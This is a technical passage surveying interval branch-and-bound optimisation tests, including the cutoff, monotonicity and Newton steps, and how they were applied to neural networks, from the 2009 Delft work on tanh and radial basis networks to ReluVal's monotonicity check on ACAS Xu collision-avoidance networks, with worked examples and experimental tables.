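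As a result, the program rarely computes second derivatives. On Shekel-5, a problem with four variables, it evaluated the function 126 times, the gradient 86 times and the Hessian only 7 times.

The 39 test problems have between 2 and 10 variables, but the number of variables did not reliably predict difficulty. Levy 12 and Schwefel 3.7 both have ten variables, yet they took 34 and 7,566 iterations respectively. The hardest problem, EX2, has only five variables and took 14,774 iterations. An older program with the same algorithm needed 41,794 on EX2. Pál and Csendes attribute the gap between the two programs to the flatness of the function, which makes the result sensitive to how tightly each program rounds its intervals.

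*A global optimization algorithm for Intlab* (Csendes, Pál and Markót, 2008) also gives results for a basic version that uses only bisection and the cutoff. The table compares the two versions on six of the 28 problems that both solved.

| Problem | Variables | Function evaluations, basic | Function, gradient and Hessian evaluations, full | Longest list, basic | Longest list, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
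| Three-hump camel | 2 | 16,779 | 327, 229, 22 | 1,128 | 19 |
| Branin | 2 | 480 | 282, 200, 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Ratz 5 | 3 | 1,235 | 1,555, 1,174, 109 | 70 | 43 |
| Shekel-10 | 4 | 1,025 | 123, 78, 6 | 55 | 17 |
| Rosenbrock | 5 | 7,063 | 4,878, 3,664, 410 | 56 | 73 |
| Levy 12 | 10 | 1,455 | 282, 194, 12 | 44 | 39 |

The full version took fewer iterations than the basic version on all 28 problems but less time on only 12. The savings varied widely. On the three-hump camel function, the full version needed about a fiftieth as many function evaluations and ran 22 times as fast. On Ratz 5, it needed more function evaluations than the basic version and also had to compute the derivatives.

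These figures don't isolate the effect of the tests. The full version also splits boxes differently and computes tighter bounds from the gradient.

On Shekel-5, at least, the full version also had to meet a stricter tolerance. It stopped once the bounds on the function over a box were less than 10⁻⁸ apart. The basic version stopped after 83 bisections of a box with four sides of length 10, too few to bring every side below 5 × 10⁻⁶. On a box of that size around the minimiser, plain interval arithmetic gives bounds at least 5 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the basic version's tolerance must have been at least 50 times looser. Comparing the two running times on this problem therefore understates how useful the tests were.

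### The cost of a Newton step

In *The Effects of the Boxing Method for Interval Subdivision Algorithms*, Csallner, Ratz and Klatte call the Newton step one of the most effective devices, but say it takes much more time than the cutoff or monotonicity test. They recommend it only where nothing else effectively limits the search. Their boxing method is one way to follow this advice. If the midpoint of a box gives a good new value for the cutoff, the algorithm skips the Newton step and splits the box into several pieces, one of which is a small box around the midpoint.

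Tapamo Kahou's 2005 thesis, *Some new Acceleration Mechanisms in Verified Global Optimization*, ranks the tests similarly. The cutoff needs no extra computation, because the algorithm has already computed the lower bound. The Newton step requires bounding every second derivative and solving a system of interval equations. The algorithm therefore applies only one Newton step at a time, partly because tests that need less computation would discard many of the boxes that further steps would produce.

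Markót and Schichl's *Bound constrained interval global optimization in the COCONUT Environment* compares two ways to compute derivatives. For a function of n variables, forward differentiation, the simpler method, takes about as much computation as n function evaluations for a gradient and n² for a Hessian. Backward differentiation, which is also standard in neural network training, computes a whole gradient with a small multiple of the work of one function evaluation, however many variables there are. This makes the monotonicity test practical in higher dimensions, but the Newton step still needs the Hessian.

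### Middle-sized boxes and boxes near a minimum

The monotonicity test is most useful on middle-sized boxes, which are small enough for the interval gradient to have a definite sign but large enough that deleting them saves many bisections. Rump's *Mathematically Rigorous Global Optimization in Floating-Point Arithmetic* gives an example with a rapidly oscillating function on [−100, 100]², which has its minimum of 0 at the origin. On the box [0.875, 1.25] × [0, 0.75], the first partial derivative lies in [0.0033, 4.9052], so it is always positive and the box cannot contain the minimum. The lower bound on the function there is 0.0413, so the cutoff test could delete this box only after the search had found a value below 0.0413.

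Near a minimiser the cutoff is much less effective, even when the best known value is the true minimum. For example, the function x² − 2x has its minimum of −1 at x = 1. On the interval [1 + d, 1 + d + h], interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1 + d² − 2h. If the best known value is −1, the cutoff can delete the interval only when d is more than √(2h). About 14 intervals of width 0.01 remain to the right of the minimiser, compared with about 141 of width 0.0001. Further bisection shrinks the remaining region but increases the number of intervals in it. Markót and Schichl call this the cluster effect.

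The monotonicity test would remove almost all of these pieces, because the derivative on the same interval lies in [2d, 2d + 2h], which is positive unless the interval touches the minimiser. But with n variables, up to 2ⁿ boxes can meet at one minimiser, and the test cannot delete any of them outright because the gradient is zero at their shared corner. This may explain the results of Pál and Csendes on Schwefel 3.7, where the longest list had 32 boxes (2⁵) with five variables and 1,024 (2¹⁰) with ten.

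The Newton step can shrink such boxes much faster than bisection, as it did near the minimum of the three-hump camel function. Experiments on the related six-hump camel function suggest how much this matters. In *On the Selection of Subdivision Directions in Interval Branch-and-Bound Methods*, Ratz and Csendes (1995) used only the cutoff and monotonicity tests, and 94 boxes remained after 500 iterations when they always bisected the widest side. A slightly different version of the algorithm in their 1997 paper had 38 left after 100 iterations, so the list was probably still growing. With all four tests, Pál and Csendes solved the problem in 130 iterations, using 25 Hessian evaluations and keeping at most 51 boxes on the list.

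Saving the Newton step for last can also be a mistake. Markót and Schichl used it early to build exclusion boxes. An ordinary descent method first finds a local minimiser. The Newton step then searches for the largest box around that minimiser that provably contains no other stationary point, and the algorithm can discard all of the box except a tiny part around the minimiser. This solved ten more problems, all with at least six variables. These were well-behaved convex problems that the Newton step could handle over the whole search region, but the original program had applied it too conservatively to solve them.

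A verifier may not have to deal with clusters. If the task is only to prove that x² − 2x stays above −1.1, intervals narrower than 0.05 are enough, even around the minimiser, because the lower bound on any interval of width h is at least −1 − 2h. Second-order tests therefore save less work in a verifier, unless the smallest margin is close to zero.

### A cheap cut from the gradient

The monotonicity test deletes nothing when an interval derivative contains zero, but Tapamo Kahou proposes a cut that can still use the derivative. The cut is much like Hansen's linear Taylor step, except that it expands the function in only one coordinate and bounds it directly over the full ranges of the others. It requires only one extra interval evaluation of the function.

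The thesis compares running times with and without this cut on 18 problems. The average saving was about 26%, and no problem became much slower. On the longest run, the time fell from 27.6 hours to 14.5. When the algorithm was given the minimum value at the start, the average saving rose to 39%. On Levy 11, an eight-variable problem, the saving rose from 12% to 86%. This is encouraging for verifiers, which also start with a fixed value to compare against.

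Markót and Schichl had less success with a similar cut, which they tested together with two other small additions. Of the 101 problems that the program solved both with and without them, 83 took about the same time. The program was slower on thirteen, by about 8% on average, and faster on five, by about 25%. Their version bounds the function with a Taylor expansion in all the variables, which gives a looser bound and may explain part of the difference.

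### What later solvers kept

The program that Markót and Schichl started from has the cutoff, the monotonicity test and the Newton step, but no concavity test. None of these experiments compares runs that differ only in whether they use the concavity test, so it is hard to say how much the test would save in such programs.

Their largest improvement came from constraint propagation, a close relative of the hull consistency that Hansen and Walster came to prefer. The program applies it both to the condition that the gradient is zero in the interior and to the condition that the function is no higher than the best known value. Constraint propagation let the program solve nine more problems and made it 21 times faster on average on those it could already solve. The other improvements together only about doubled its speed.

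Other work has improved the treatment of the boundary, where Hansen's Newton step and concavity test need special precautions. *Interval Tests and Contractors Based on Optimality Conditions for Bound-Constrained Global Optimization* (Granvilliers, 2020) introduces a contraction based on the first-order conditions for a minimum over a box. For each variable, one of three things must hold: the derivative is zero, the variable is at its lower limit and the derivative is not negative, or the variable is at its upper limit and the derivative is not positive. If a derivative is positive throughout a box, only the lower limit remains possible, so the box shrinks to that face, or is discarded if it does not reach that limit. This is the monotonicity test, which Granvilliers proves is a special case of the new contraction.

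All four of Hansen's tests were still in use in 2026. In *Advanced Geometrical Test for Interval Branch and Bound methods*, Gencsi and G.-Tóth (2026) apply the cutoff, the monotonicity test, the concavity test and the Newton step in that order, so that the tests needing the least extra information come first. They skip the concavity test and the Newton step on boxes much longer in one direction than another.

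Their solver also handles problems with constraints. At a constrained minimum, the gradients of the function and of the active constraints must balance, and checking this over a box requires solving a system of interval equations. The new test first examines the signs of the gradients, which is sometimes enough to rule out a balance. On 374 test cases, the best combination using this test made the solver 2.1 times as fast.

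Most of the evidence on Hansen's tests comes from problems with few variables. Of the 39 problems that Pál and Csendes used, 31 have at most five. Markót and Schichl tested problems with up to 50 variables, with time limits of one to ten minutes. Their original program solved 79% of the problems with up to five variables, 27% of those with 6 to 20, and 10% of those with 21 to 50. With all the improvements, these shares rose to 86%, 48% and 50%, although the last group had only ten problems. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, which is within the range where Hansen's tests have worked well, but the networks' formulas are far longer than those of the usual test functions, which can make interval bounds looser.

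## Interval optimisation applied to tanh and radial basis networks (Delft, 2009)

De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, aerospace engineers at Delft University of Technology, used interval branch and bound on neural networks nine years before ReluVal. In *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (2009), they kept a network's weights fixed and searched a box of inputs for the highest output. Proving that an output stays below a limit requires nearly the same search.

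The problem came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most long-run reward. Here a network estimates the future reward for each combination of state and action. To choose an action, the agent holds the state fixed and looks for the action with the highest output. It needs the same maximum to update the network's weights, so it has to solve a global optimisation problem at every time step. The engineers wanted every maximiser, so that the agent would know all the equally good actions. They had already combined interval analysis with this kind of learning in *Continuous State and Action Advantage-learning Using Interval Analysis and Neural Networks* (2007).

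The networks have one hidden layer, and their output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. In a tanh network, each unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, to a weighted sum of the inputs. In a radial basis network, each unit has a centre in the input space, and its response falls off exponentially with the squared distance from that centre. Both types are smooth, without the kinks of ReLU networks, so all of Hansen's tests could apply.

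### The additions to branch and bound

For a maximum, the best known value is the highest output found so far, and the cutoff discards any box whose upper bound is below it. De Weerdt and colleagues added midpoint evaluation, a derivative test and a contraction to this basic loop. They took these from Li, Li and Du (2007), whose *A Global Optimization Algorithm based on Interval Analysis* combined three ways of discarding boxes to find the network weights with the lowest error. Training is a much larger search than optimising over inputs, because the variables are the weights and biases. A tanh network with three inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 51 weights and biases, but once these are fixed, the search covers only the three inputs.

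A network with one input and two tanh units is enough to show how the additions work:

f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), for x in [0, 1].

The maximum of f is about 0.3003, at x ≈ 0.531. Interval arithmetic over the whole of [0, 1] gives a lower bound of −0.76, which is useless as a best known value. Evaluating f at the midpoint gives 0.2995, which is almost the maximum.

The derivative test is Hansen's monotonicity test with the signs reversed. On [0.75, 1], the derivative of f lies in [−0.456, −0.058], so f decreases throughout and the algorithm can discard the box. The cutoff could not discard the box even if the best known value were the true maximum, because the upper bound on f there is 0.329.

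As in Hansen's version, the algorithm may reduce a box on the border of the search space to a face instead of deleting it. The box [0.75, 1] touches the border at 1, but its highest output is at 0.75, in the interior of the search space, so the algorithm can still delete it. If the search space were [0.75, 1], the algorithm would keep the point 0.75.

### A Newton step towards the best known value

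De Weerdt and colleagues call their contraction a Newton step, but it uses the interval for the first derivative together with the best known value. The interval Newton step in Hansen's algorithm searches for zeros of the gradient, so it does not use the best known value.

The reasoning concerns one input at a time. Let Dᵢ be the interval for the derivative with respect to input i over the box, and let c be some value of that input. Let u be an upper bound on the output over the slice of the box where xᵢ = c. By the mean value theorem, a point of the box can reach the best known value f* only if

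f* ≤ u + (xᵢ − c)d for some d in Dᵢ.

The algorithm removes the values of xᵢ for which this is impossible. In each iteration it does so from two different values of c.

On the example's box [0.5, 1], the derivative interval is [−0.646, 0.420]. It contains zero, so the derivative test has no effect. At the right-hand end, f is 0.2024. Moving left by s can raise f by at most 0.646s, so reaching 0.2995 takes a move of at least 0.15. The contraction therefore removes everything to the right of about 0.85, which is 30% of the box.

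The ordinary Newton method looks for the point where a function takes a given value by dividing the remaining difference by the slope. The Delft contraction applies this to the network's output with the value f*, while Hansen's Newton step applies it to the gradient with the value zero. The Delft version is therefore a cutoff that can remove part of a box, like Hansen's linear Taylor step and even more like the one-coordinate cut in Tapamo Kahou's thesis.

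The contraction needs no second derivatives and, like any cutoff, is safe on the border. But it converges more slowly near a maximiser. Suppose the output is a parabola, the box is centred on its peak and f* is already exact. Even with perfectly tight derivative bounds, expanding from both ends only halves the width of the box, as bisection would, though without producing a second box. Hansen's Newton step can shrink such a box far more, as it did near the camel function's minimum.

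### Tighter bounds from Taylor models and polynomial sets

Every input feeds every hidden unit, so each input appears in the formula for the output once per hidden unit, which makes the dependency problem severe. Even with two hidden units, interval arithmetic bounds f on [0.5, 1] by [0, 0.502], about five times as wide as the true range of [0.202, 0.300]. De Weerdt and colleagues saw no way to rewrite a network's formula with fewer occurrences of each input, as one can try to do for most test functions, so they looked for bounds that contain more information about the shape of the output.

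They first tried Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that contains the error. For a single tanh unit, expanding to first order around zero gives the polynomial z. On [−0.1, 0.1] the error is at most about 0.001, so the model is accurate there. On [−2, 2] the same calculation gives an error interval of about ±3.9, although tanh always stays within [−1, 1]. The problem is worse for radial basis units, because their higher derivatives contain powers of the inputs, whereas those of tanh depend only on tanh itself. The algorithm therefore also computes the plain interval bounds and uses whichever are tighter, which on large boxes are mostly the plain ones.

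The first-order model requires intervals for the second derivatives over the box. De Weerdt and colleagues did not include a concavity test, although with these intervals it would have required little more than checking some signs. In a search for a maximum, the test discards a box if a diagonal second derivative is positive throughout it.

The paper's own alternative, the polynomial set, bounds each hidden unit with one polynomial above and another below. For tanh these are straight lines. The lower line starts at the left end of the curve and the upper line ends at its right end, and each is as steep as it can be without crossing the curve. Neither line leaves the range that interval arithmetic gives for the unit, so the result is never worse. Summing the lines, weighted by the output weights, gives two linear functions that enclose the network's output. For radial basis units the polynomials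 are linear in the squared distance from the unit's centre, so the final bounds are quadratic in the inputs.

On [0.5, 1], the upper line for the example falls from 0.431 at the left end to 0.202 at the right, which improves the upper bound from 0.502 to 0.431. At x ≈ 0.79 the line drops below the best known value, 0.2995, so the algorithm can remove everything to the right of that point. This cut is larger than the one from the derivative interval, and it doesn't require the network's gradient.

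Hansen had proposed a related approach in 1975 that used a single polynomial with interval coefficients, which the Delft paper contrasts with its own pair of ordinary polynomials. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds of the same general form as the polynomial sets for tanh, and *Clip-and-Verify* uses such bounds to shrink boxes.

### Which version was fastest

The experiments used randomly initialised networks with one, two or three inputs. For each hidden layer size, de Weerdt and colleagues generated batches of 250 networks and ran six versions of the algorithm on each: plain interval bounds, Taylor models and polynomial sets, each with and without contraction. The target width for the boxes was 1% of the input range in each dimension. The programs ran in MATLAB with INTLAB, the toolbox that Pál and Csendes also used. De Weerdt and colleagues compared relative running times but not numbers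 of boxes.

Polynomial sets with contraction were fastest for all the radial basis networks and for the tanh networks with two or three inputs. For tanh networks with one input and few hidden units, plain interval bounds without contraction were faster, because computing better bounds took more time than it saved by reducing the number of boxes. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units, but rose considerably with each additional input. The advantage of polynomial sets also grew with the number of inputs. The networks tested had at most three inputs, while the aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five, and random weights may give the output function a different shape from trained ones.

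With plain interval bounds, the contraction made the algorithm slower. This is surprising because Tapamo Kahou's very similar cut saved time on average. De Weerdt and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra computation and to loose derivative intervals, which meant the contraction could remove little. Judging by the formula, the extra computation comes from bounding the output separately for each input and each expansion point, so a box with three inputs needs six bounds. Contraction did help the versions with Taylor models and polynomial sets when the hidden layer was small. De Weerdt and colleagues predicted that it would also help with larger layers if the algorithm continued to smaller boxes.

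The Delft experiments did not include runs with the best known value fixed in advance, as it is in a verifier. They also did not include runs without the monotonicity test, so they do not measure how much computation that test saves on a network.

### From Delft to network verification

The Delft group continued with interval analysis, but mostly for control problems. De Weerdt's doctoral thesis, *Interval Analysis, Contributions to static and dynamic optimization*, followed in 2010, and de Weerdt, van Kampen and colleagues used the method to find optimal trajectories in *Trajectory Optimization Based on Interval Analysis*. In engine control, *A study on global optimization and deep neural network modeling method* again combines interval analysis with a network, in this case a deep network model of an engine.

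The link to verification is much weaker. In the paper on ReluVal, Wang and colleagues explicitly build on interval analysis and mention its success in global optimisation. Their references include Moore, Kearfott and a software package for interval Newton and bisection, but not Hansen or de Weerdt. So they knew of interval optimisation but don't appear to have known that someone had already applied it to networks.

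Tibor Csendes's group at the University of Szeged produced many of the experiments on Hansen's tests, and Csendes also works on network verification with Balázs Bánhelyi and others. But their verification methods use bounds on the network's output, not on its derivatives.

An early version, described in *A reliable algorithm to determine adversary example free zones* (Csendes, Balogh and colleagues, 2021), starts from an image and widens the interval for every pixel by one percentage point at a time. It continues as long as the output interval stays on the same side of 0.5, so that the classification cannot change. For four example images, this proved that every pixel could vary by between 2% and 8%. A related method finds patches of an image in which the pixels may take any value without changing the classification. *Adversarial Example Free Zones for Specific Inputs and Neural Networks*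 (Csendes, Balogh and colleagues) reports patches of 88 to 190 pixels in 784-pixel images, with ten images taking about half an hour.

Overestimation soon became the main obstacle here too. In *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks*, Csendes (2024) proves an upper limit on the overestimation that grows by a factor of 2mW² for every two layers, where m is the number of neurons per layer and W bounds the size of the weights. Csendes suggests affine arithmetic and ReluVal's symbolic propagation, which both tighten the output bound.

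Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) measured how well such remedies work in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*. The table gives their results for a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons and input intervals 0.02 wide.

| Method | Average output width | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain interval arithmetic | 1,088.51 | 0.058 |
| Symbolic propagation | 1.20 | 0.092 |
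| Affine arithmetic | 9.35 | 0.093 |
| Separate upper and lower functions | 123.84 | 11.10 |

Symbolic propagation made the output interval about 900 times narrower and took less than twice as long. Because better output bounds could bring gains this large, derivative tests may have seemed a low priority. The method with separate upper and lower functions resembles the polynomial sets, but Szász and Bánhelyi do not cite the Delft paper, and neither does Csendes.

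Symbolic propagation can also make a derivative test unnecessary. If a box has no unstable neurons, a ReLU network is linear there and the symbolic formula is exact. Its coefficients are the partial derivatives, so a monotonicity test would add nothing. Larger boxes are more likely to have unstable neurons. On a network with 128 hidden neurons, Csendes counted 310 test images with at least one unstable neuron when the input intervals were 0.001 wide, and 9,178 when they were 0.1 wide. Derivative tests could therefore still help on the larger boxes, which are the ones of practical interest.

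Daniel Zombori, a doctoral student in the same group, argues in *Development and Application of Global Optimization Methods* (2025) that overestimation and the explosion in the number of boxes make branch and bound impractical for verifying networks, and uses mixed-integer linear programming instead. His argument is convincing for images with 784 pixels but too sweeping for networks with few inputs, on which verifiers such as PyRAT do bisect the input box. The thesis describes branch and bound with splitting alone and doesn't consider whether derivative tests would reduce the number of boxes. Much of it concerns rounding errors, which can invalidate a verifier's proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) also deals with the reliability of verification, for deployed networks.

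The group had the tools. In *Nonlinear Symbolic Transformations for Interval Optimization Problems*, Csendes and Antal use Pál and Csendes's optimiser and describe the interval Newton step as potentially very efficient when combined with the monotonicity test. They list "verification of neural networks" as a keyword, but all their test problems are ordinary functions. The kinks of ReLU networks are a good reason not to carry over the Newton step and the concavity test unchanged, but a weaker reason to leave out the monotonicity test, which can work with generalised gradients.

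## ReluVal's monotonicity check on aircraft collision-avoidance networks (2018)

The verifier ReluVal uses a version of the monotonicity test. If a partial derivative keeps its sign over a box, ReluVal replaces the box with two opposite faces, whereas Hansen's test keeps one face or deletes the box.

### The interval gradient

ReluVal computes the interval gradient in two passes. The forward pass bounds the input of every ReLU over the current box and records an interval for that ReLU's slope, called a mask:

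- [0, 0] if the input is never positive, because the output is then always zero.
- [1, 1] if the input is never negative, because the ReLU then leaves it unchanged.
- [0, 1] if the unit is unstable.

The backward pass starts from the weights of the last layer and works back to the network's inputs. For a network with L layers of weights, it computes

G = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁ W₁,

where Wᵢ holds the weights of layer i and Dᵢ has that layer's masks on its diagonal. This is ordinary backpropagation with intervals as the slopes of the ReLUs.

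The toy steering network computes f(x, y) = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y). If the masks of its two units are D and E, the interval gradient is

D·(2, 3) − E·(1, 1).

On the original box, with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], both units are always active, so both masks are [1, 1] and the gradient is (1, 2). On the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], both units are unstable and the gradient is ([−1, 2], [−1, 3]). Both intervals contain zero, so the test fails. This is the correct result, because f rises in some parts of this box and falls in others.

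The check is most useful between these extremes. On [−3, −2] × [2.5, 3], the first unit's input lies in [1.5, 5] and the second's in [−0.5, 1], so only the second is unstable. The gradient lies in ([1, 2], [2, 3]), so f increases with both inputs and ranges from f(−3, 2.5) = 1.5 to f(−2, 3) = 4. ReluVal's symbolic propagation replaces the unstable unit with its range, [0, 1], and gives the wider bounds [0.5, 5]. If the property were that f stays below 4.5, the signs of the derivatives would prove it without the bisection that the symbolic bounds would need.

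This reasoning holds despite the kinks of a ReLU network, because along any line parallel to an input axis the output consists of straight pieces, and G contains the slope of each piece. Inside the box, G also contains Clarke's generalised gradient, the set of slopes that replaces the derivative at a kink.

The masks lose information, however. For example, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) never decreases on [−1, 1], because both units switch on at x = 0 and the true slope is either 0 or 1. But the masks allow one unit to be on while the other is off, which gives a slope interval of [−1, 2]. This is the dependency problem again, and in a deep network it can compound from layer to layer. Later methods give tighter bounds on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives.

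ReluVal bisects the input with the largest product of interval width and maximum absolute slope. Wang and colleagues take this rule, the smear function, from Kearfott's work on interval methods. On the toy network's original box, the products are 2 × 1 = 2 for x and 4 × 2 = 8 for y, so ReluVal bisects y.

The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from this formula because it uses only the upper end of each gradient interval. For a derivative in [−5, 1], it would take the slope to be 1 instead of 5. That could lead to a poor choice of split but not a false proof, since splitting removes nothing from the region.

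Once ReluVal has the gradient for this purpose, the monotonicity check takes almost no extra computation. It only has to look at the signs.

### Keeping two faces

If the derivative with respect to an input is strictly positive or strictly negative over the box, ReluVal replaces that input's interval with its two endpoints and keeps the other inputs as intervals. The reasoning is that if neither endpoint allows a violation, no value between them can. ReluVal then doesn't need to bisect that input again within the box.

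If a property sets a single limit on the output, only one of the two faces needs checking. For example, if the output increases with an input and must stay below 20, only the face with the highest value of that input needs checking. ReluVal also allows a property to set both a lower and an upper limit on the same output. Both faces are then useful, because the lowest output is on one and the highest is on the other.

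If k inputs are monotone, replacing each with its two endpoints leaves 2ᵏ faces, while Hansen's rule leaves at most one. Both inputs are monotone on the toy network's original box, so its four corners give outputs of 6, 8, 14 and 16. Only the largest, 16, needs to be checked against a limit of 20. With five monotone inputs, there would be 32 corners.

### Could a verifier delete the box?

Hansen's algorithm can delete an entire box if the face with the lowest function values lies inside the initial box. A verifier could do the same, with one precaution for ReLU networks.

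Let B be the whole input region and m the margin function. Suppose m strictly increases with one input, xⱼ, throughout a box X. Suppose also that the face of X where xⱼ is smallest does not lie on the boundary of B. The proof that X can be deleted has four steps:

1. Since m is continuous and B is closed and bounded, m reaches its lowest value over B at some point p.
2. The point p cannot lie in X above the lower face, because reducing xⱼ would lower m.
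3. Nor can p lie on the lower face, as long as m still increases with xⱼ just below it. Reducing xⱼ would then lead out of X, but not out of B, and would lower m.
4. The point p therefore lies outside X. The same argument applies to every deleted box, so p must be in one of the remaining boxes. If the verifier proves that m is positive on all of those, m is positive at p and hence everywhere in B, including the deleted boxes.

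For a smooth function, the condition in step 3 holds automatically, because a derivative that is positive on the face is also positive just beyond it. But in a ReLU network, the slope can jump at the face. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has its minimum over [−1, 1] at 0. If a verifier cuts the interval at 0, ReluVal's masks give a slope of 1 on the right half and −1 on the left half, so the verifier would delete both halves and lose the minimum. If the margin were |x| − 0.1, it would wrongly conclude that the property holds.

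The remedy is to treat a unit as unstable whenever its input can be exactly zero. Both units in the example then have the mask [0, 1] on each half, the slope interval becomes [−1, 1], and the verifier deletes nothing. Any unit that still counts as stable has a nonzero input everywhere on the box, including its faces. It therefore stays stable a little way beyond the face, so the interval gradient is valid there too, as step 3 requires. ReluVal's own masks treat a unit as stable if its input only touches zero, but this is harmless because ReluVal keeps both faces.

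In the toy example, the margin, 20 − f, decreases with y. If the verifier cuts the original box at y = 3, the lowest margin on the half with y in [1, 3] is on the face y = 3. That face lies inside the region, so the verifier can delete this half without bounding the output. It can collapse the other half to the outer face, y = 5, and then to the corner (6, 5), where the margin is 4.

Deleting a sub-box proves that a lower margin exists elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the margin in the deleted sub-box is positive. Deletion would therefore rule out ReluVal's option to map the safe and unsafe parts of the region. In one test, Wang and colleagues varied the distance to the intruder from 400 to 10,000 and fixed the other four inputs. ReluVal split this range into about 262,000 pieces, proved that the network gives the required advice at distances up to 6,402.36, and found counterexamples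 at greater distances. If the margin decreased steadily with distance, a verifier that deleted boxes would keep only the point at 10,000. It would find that the property fails, but not where the failures begin.

Collapsing a box to one face avoids this loss, because the lowest margin in the box is on that face. Deleting a box may also delay finding a counterexample that ReluVal would have found immediately by testing the box's midpoint.

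### Properties that compare several outputs

Each ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. Of the 15 properties that Wang and colleagues tested, 14 compare scores with each other and one limits a single score.

For these properties, the derivative that matters is that of the margin. Knowing that every score is monotone is not enough. Suppose two scores depend on one input x in [0, 2]:

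u = 3x − 2ReLU(x − 1) and v = 1 + x + 2ReLU(x − 1).

Both scores increase throughout. If the property is that u stays below v, it holds at x = 0, where the scores are 0 and 1, and at x = 2, where they are 4 and 5. But it fails at x = 1, where they are 3 and 2. Checking only the endpoints would miss the violation. The margin is

v − u = 1 − 2x + 4ReLU(x − 1),

and its interval derivative is −2 + 4·[0, 1] = [−2, 2]. This contains zero, so a check on the margin would not replace the interval with its endpoints.

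The verifier should subtract one score from the other before it computes the gradient, for example by adding the subtraction to the network as an extra linear layer, so that terms both scores share cancel. If an unstable unit adds five times its output to each score, it has no effect on their difference. Bounding the two derivatives separately and then subtracting the intervals would instead give the unit a contribution of [−5, 5] times the slope of its input.

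Wang and colleagues define the monotonicity check for one output at a time and do not explain how ReluVal applies it to comparisons. In their introduction, they use the endpoints to bound the output's range. This is also sound for comparisons, because a monotone score takes its extreme values on the two faces, and the verifier can compare the resulting ranges. In the example, the ranges [0, 4] and [1, 5] overlap, so the verifier would continue to split. Later in the paper, Wang and colleagues instead infer that if there is no violation at the endpoints, there is none between them. For a comparison, this inference requires a monotone margin. It is unclear from the paper which version ReluVal's code uses.

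Some properties compare one score with several others. One such property requires that the network not advise clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It fails only if the clear-of-conflict score is lower than all four other scores. Subtracting each of the other scores from the clear-of-conflict score gives four differences, and the property holds if at least one is positive. The margin is therefore the largest difference. If all four differences increase with an input, so does the largest. If one increases and another decreases, the largest may not be monotonic. For example, the larger of x and −x is |x|, which decreases and then increases.

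The opposite property, that strong right has the lowest score, is easier to check. A single lower score violates it, so the verifier can compare strong right's score with each of the others separately, and the signs don't have to agree across these comparisons.

Sorting the 15 properties in this way gives three groups:

| What the property requires | Number of properties | What a sign test needs |
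|---|---|---|
| One score stays below a fixed limit | 1 | The derivative of that score keeps its sign |
| One score is below another, or below all the others | 9 | The derivative of each difference keeps its sign, but the signs may differ |
| A score is not the lowest or not the highest, or one of two given scores is the lowest | 5 | Differences that must fail together have derivatives of the same sign |

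So for about a third of the properties, the test has to determine several signs, and those signs have to agree. These conditions are harder to satisfy than the condition for a single output.

### How much the check saved

The 45 ACAS Xu networks each have six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Their five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. Ten of the 15 properties came from earlier work on Reluplex, a verifier based on a logic solver, and Wang and colleagues added five. Some properties apply to nearly all the networks and others to only one, so there are 176 combinations of network and property.

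ReluVal was about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. This was an important result in 2018, but later verifiers soon overtook ReluVal. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the monotonicity check. Wang and colleagues separately report how much each of ReluVal's main techniques saved. Depth is the number of successive bisections needed to reach a sub-box.

| Technique | Reduction in greatest depth | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in running time |
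|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic interval propagation | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choosing the split from the gradient | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity check | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

The monotonicity check saved by far the least, at 17%, but it is still worthwhile because it uses a gradient ReluVal has already computed.

A small reduction in depth can save a larger share of the time, because the number of boxes roughly doubles with each level. In a balanced tree 20 levels deep, reducing the depth by 0.497% would remove only a tenth of a level but about 7% of the boxes. Wang and colleagues add that the check cannot help at shallow depths, where the gradient intervals are too loose, but helps a lot when the search goes deep. Monotonicity checks in interval optimisation behave the same way.

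The table's baseline is unclear. The caption compares all three techniques with naive interval arithmetic, while the text compares the gradient-based choice of split with choosing inputs in sequence or at random. If the 16.91% is relative to a program with naive interval bounds, it may not apply to one with symbolic propagation, which already gives exact bounds on many small boxes. The figure is much more informative if the baseline is the full program without the check.

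It is also unclear how the averages weight the properties. Checking one property, that the clear-of-conflict score is never the highest when the intruder is distant and slow, took about two thirds of ReluVal's total running time. An average based on total time would mostly reflect that property.

Even with a clear baseline, the experiment would not measure Hansen's version of the test, because ReluVal keeps two faces where one is often enough and never deletes an interior box. Changing either behavior could increase the saving, but the ablation did not test this.

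### The check in later verifiers

Within months, the same team replaced input bisection with splitting on unstable neurons in their next verifier, Neurify. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) reports that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on the ACAS Xu properties. Neurify uses ReluVal's gradient calculation to decide which neuron to split, but the paper's description of the method includes no monotonicity check.

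The check doesn't carry over directly to neuron splitting, because the resulting pieces are generally not boxes. If a split cuts a box along the line 2x + 3y = 0 and the margin decreases as x increases, the lowest margin may lie on that line instead of on a face of the box, so checking the faces is not enough. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) faces the same difficulty, because it splits the input region along arbitrary hyperplanes to make more neurons linear.

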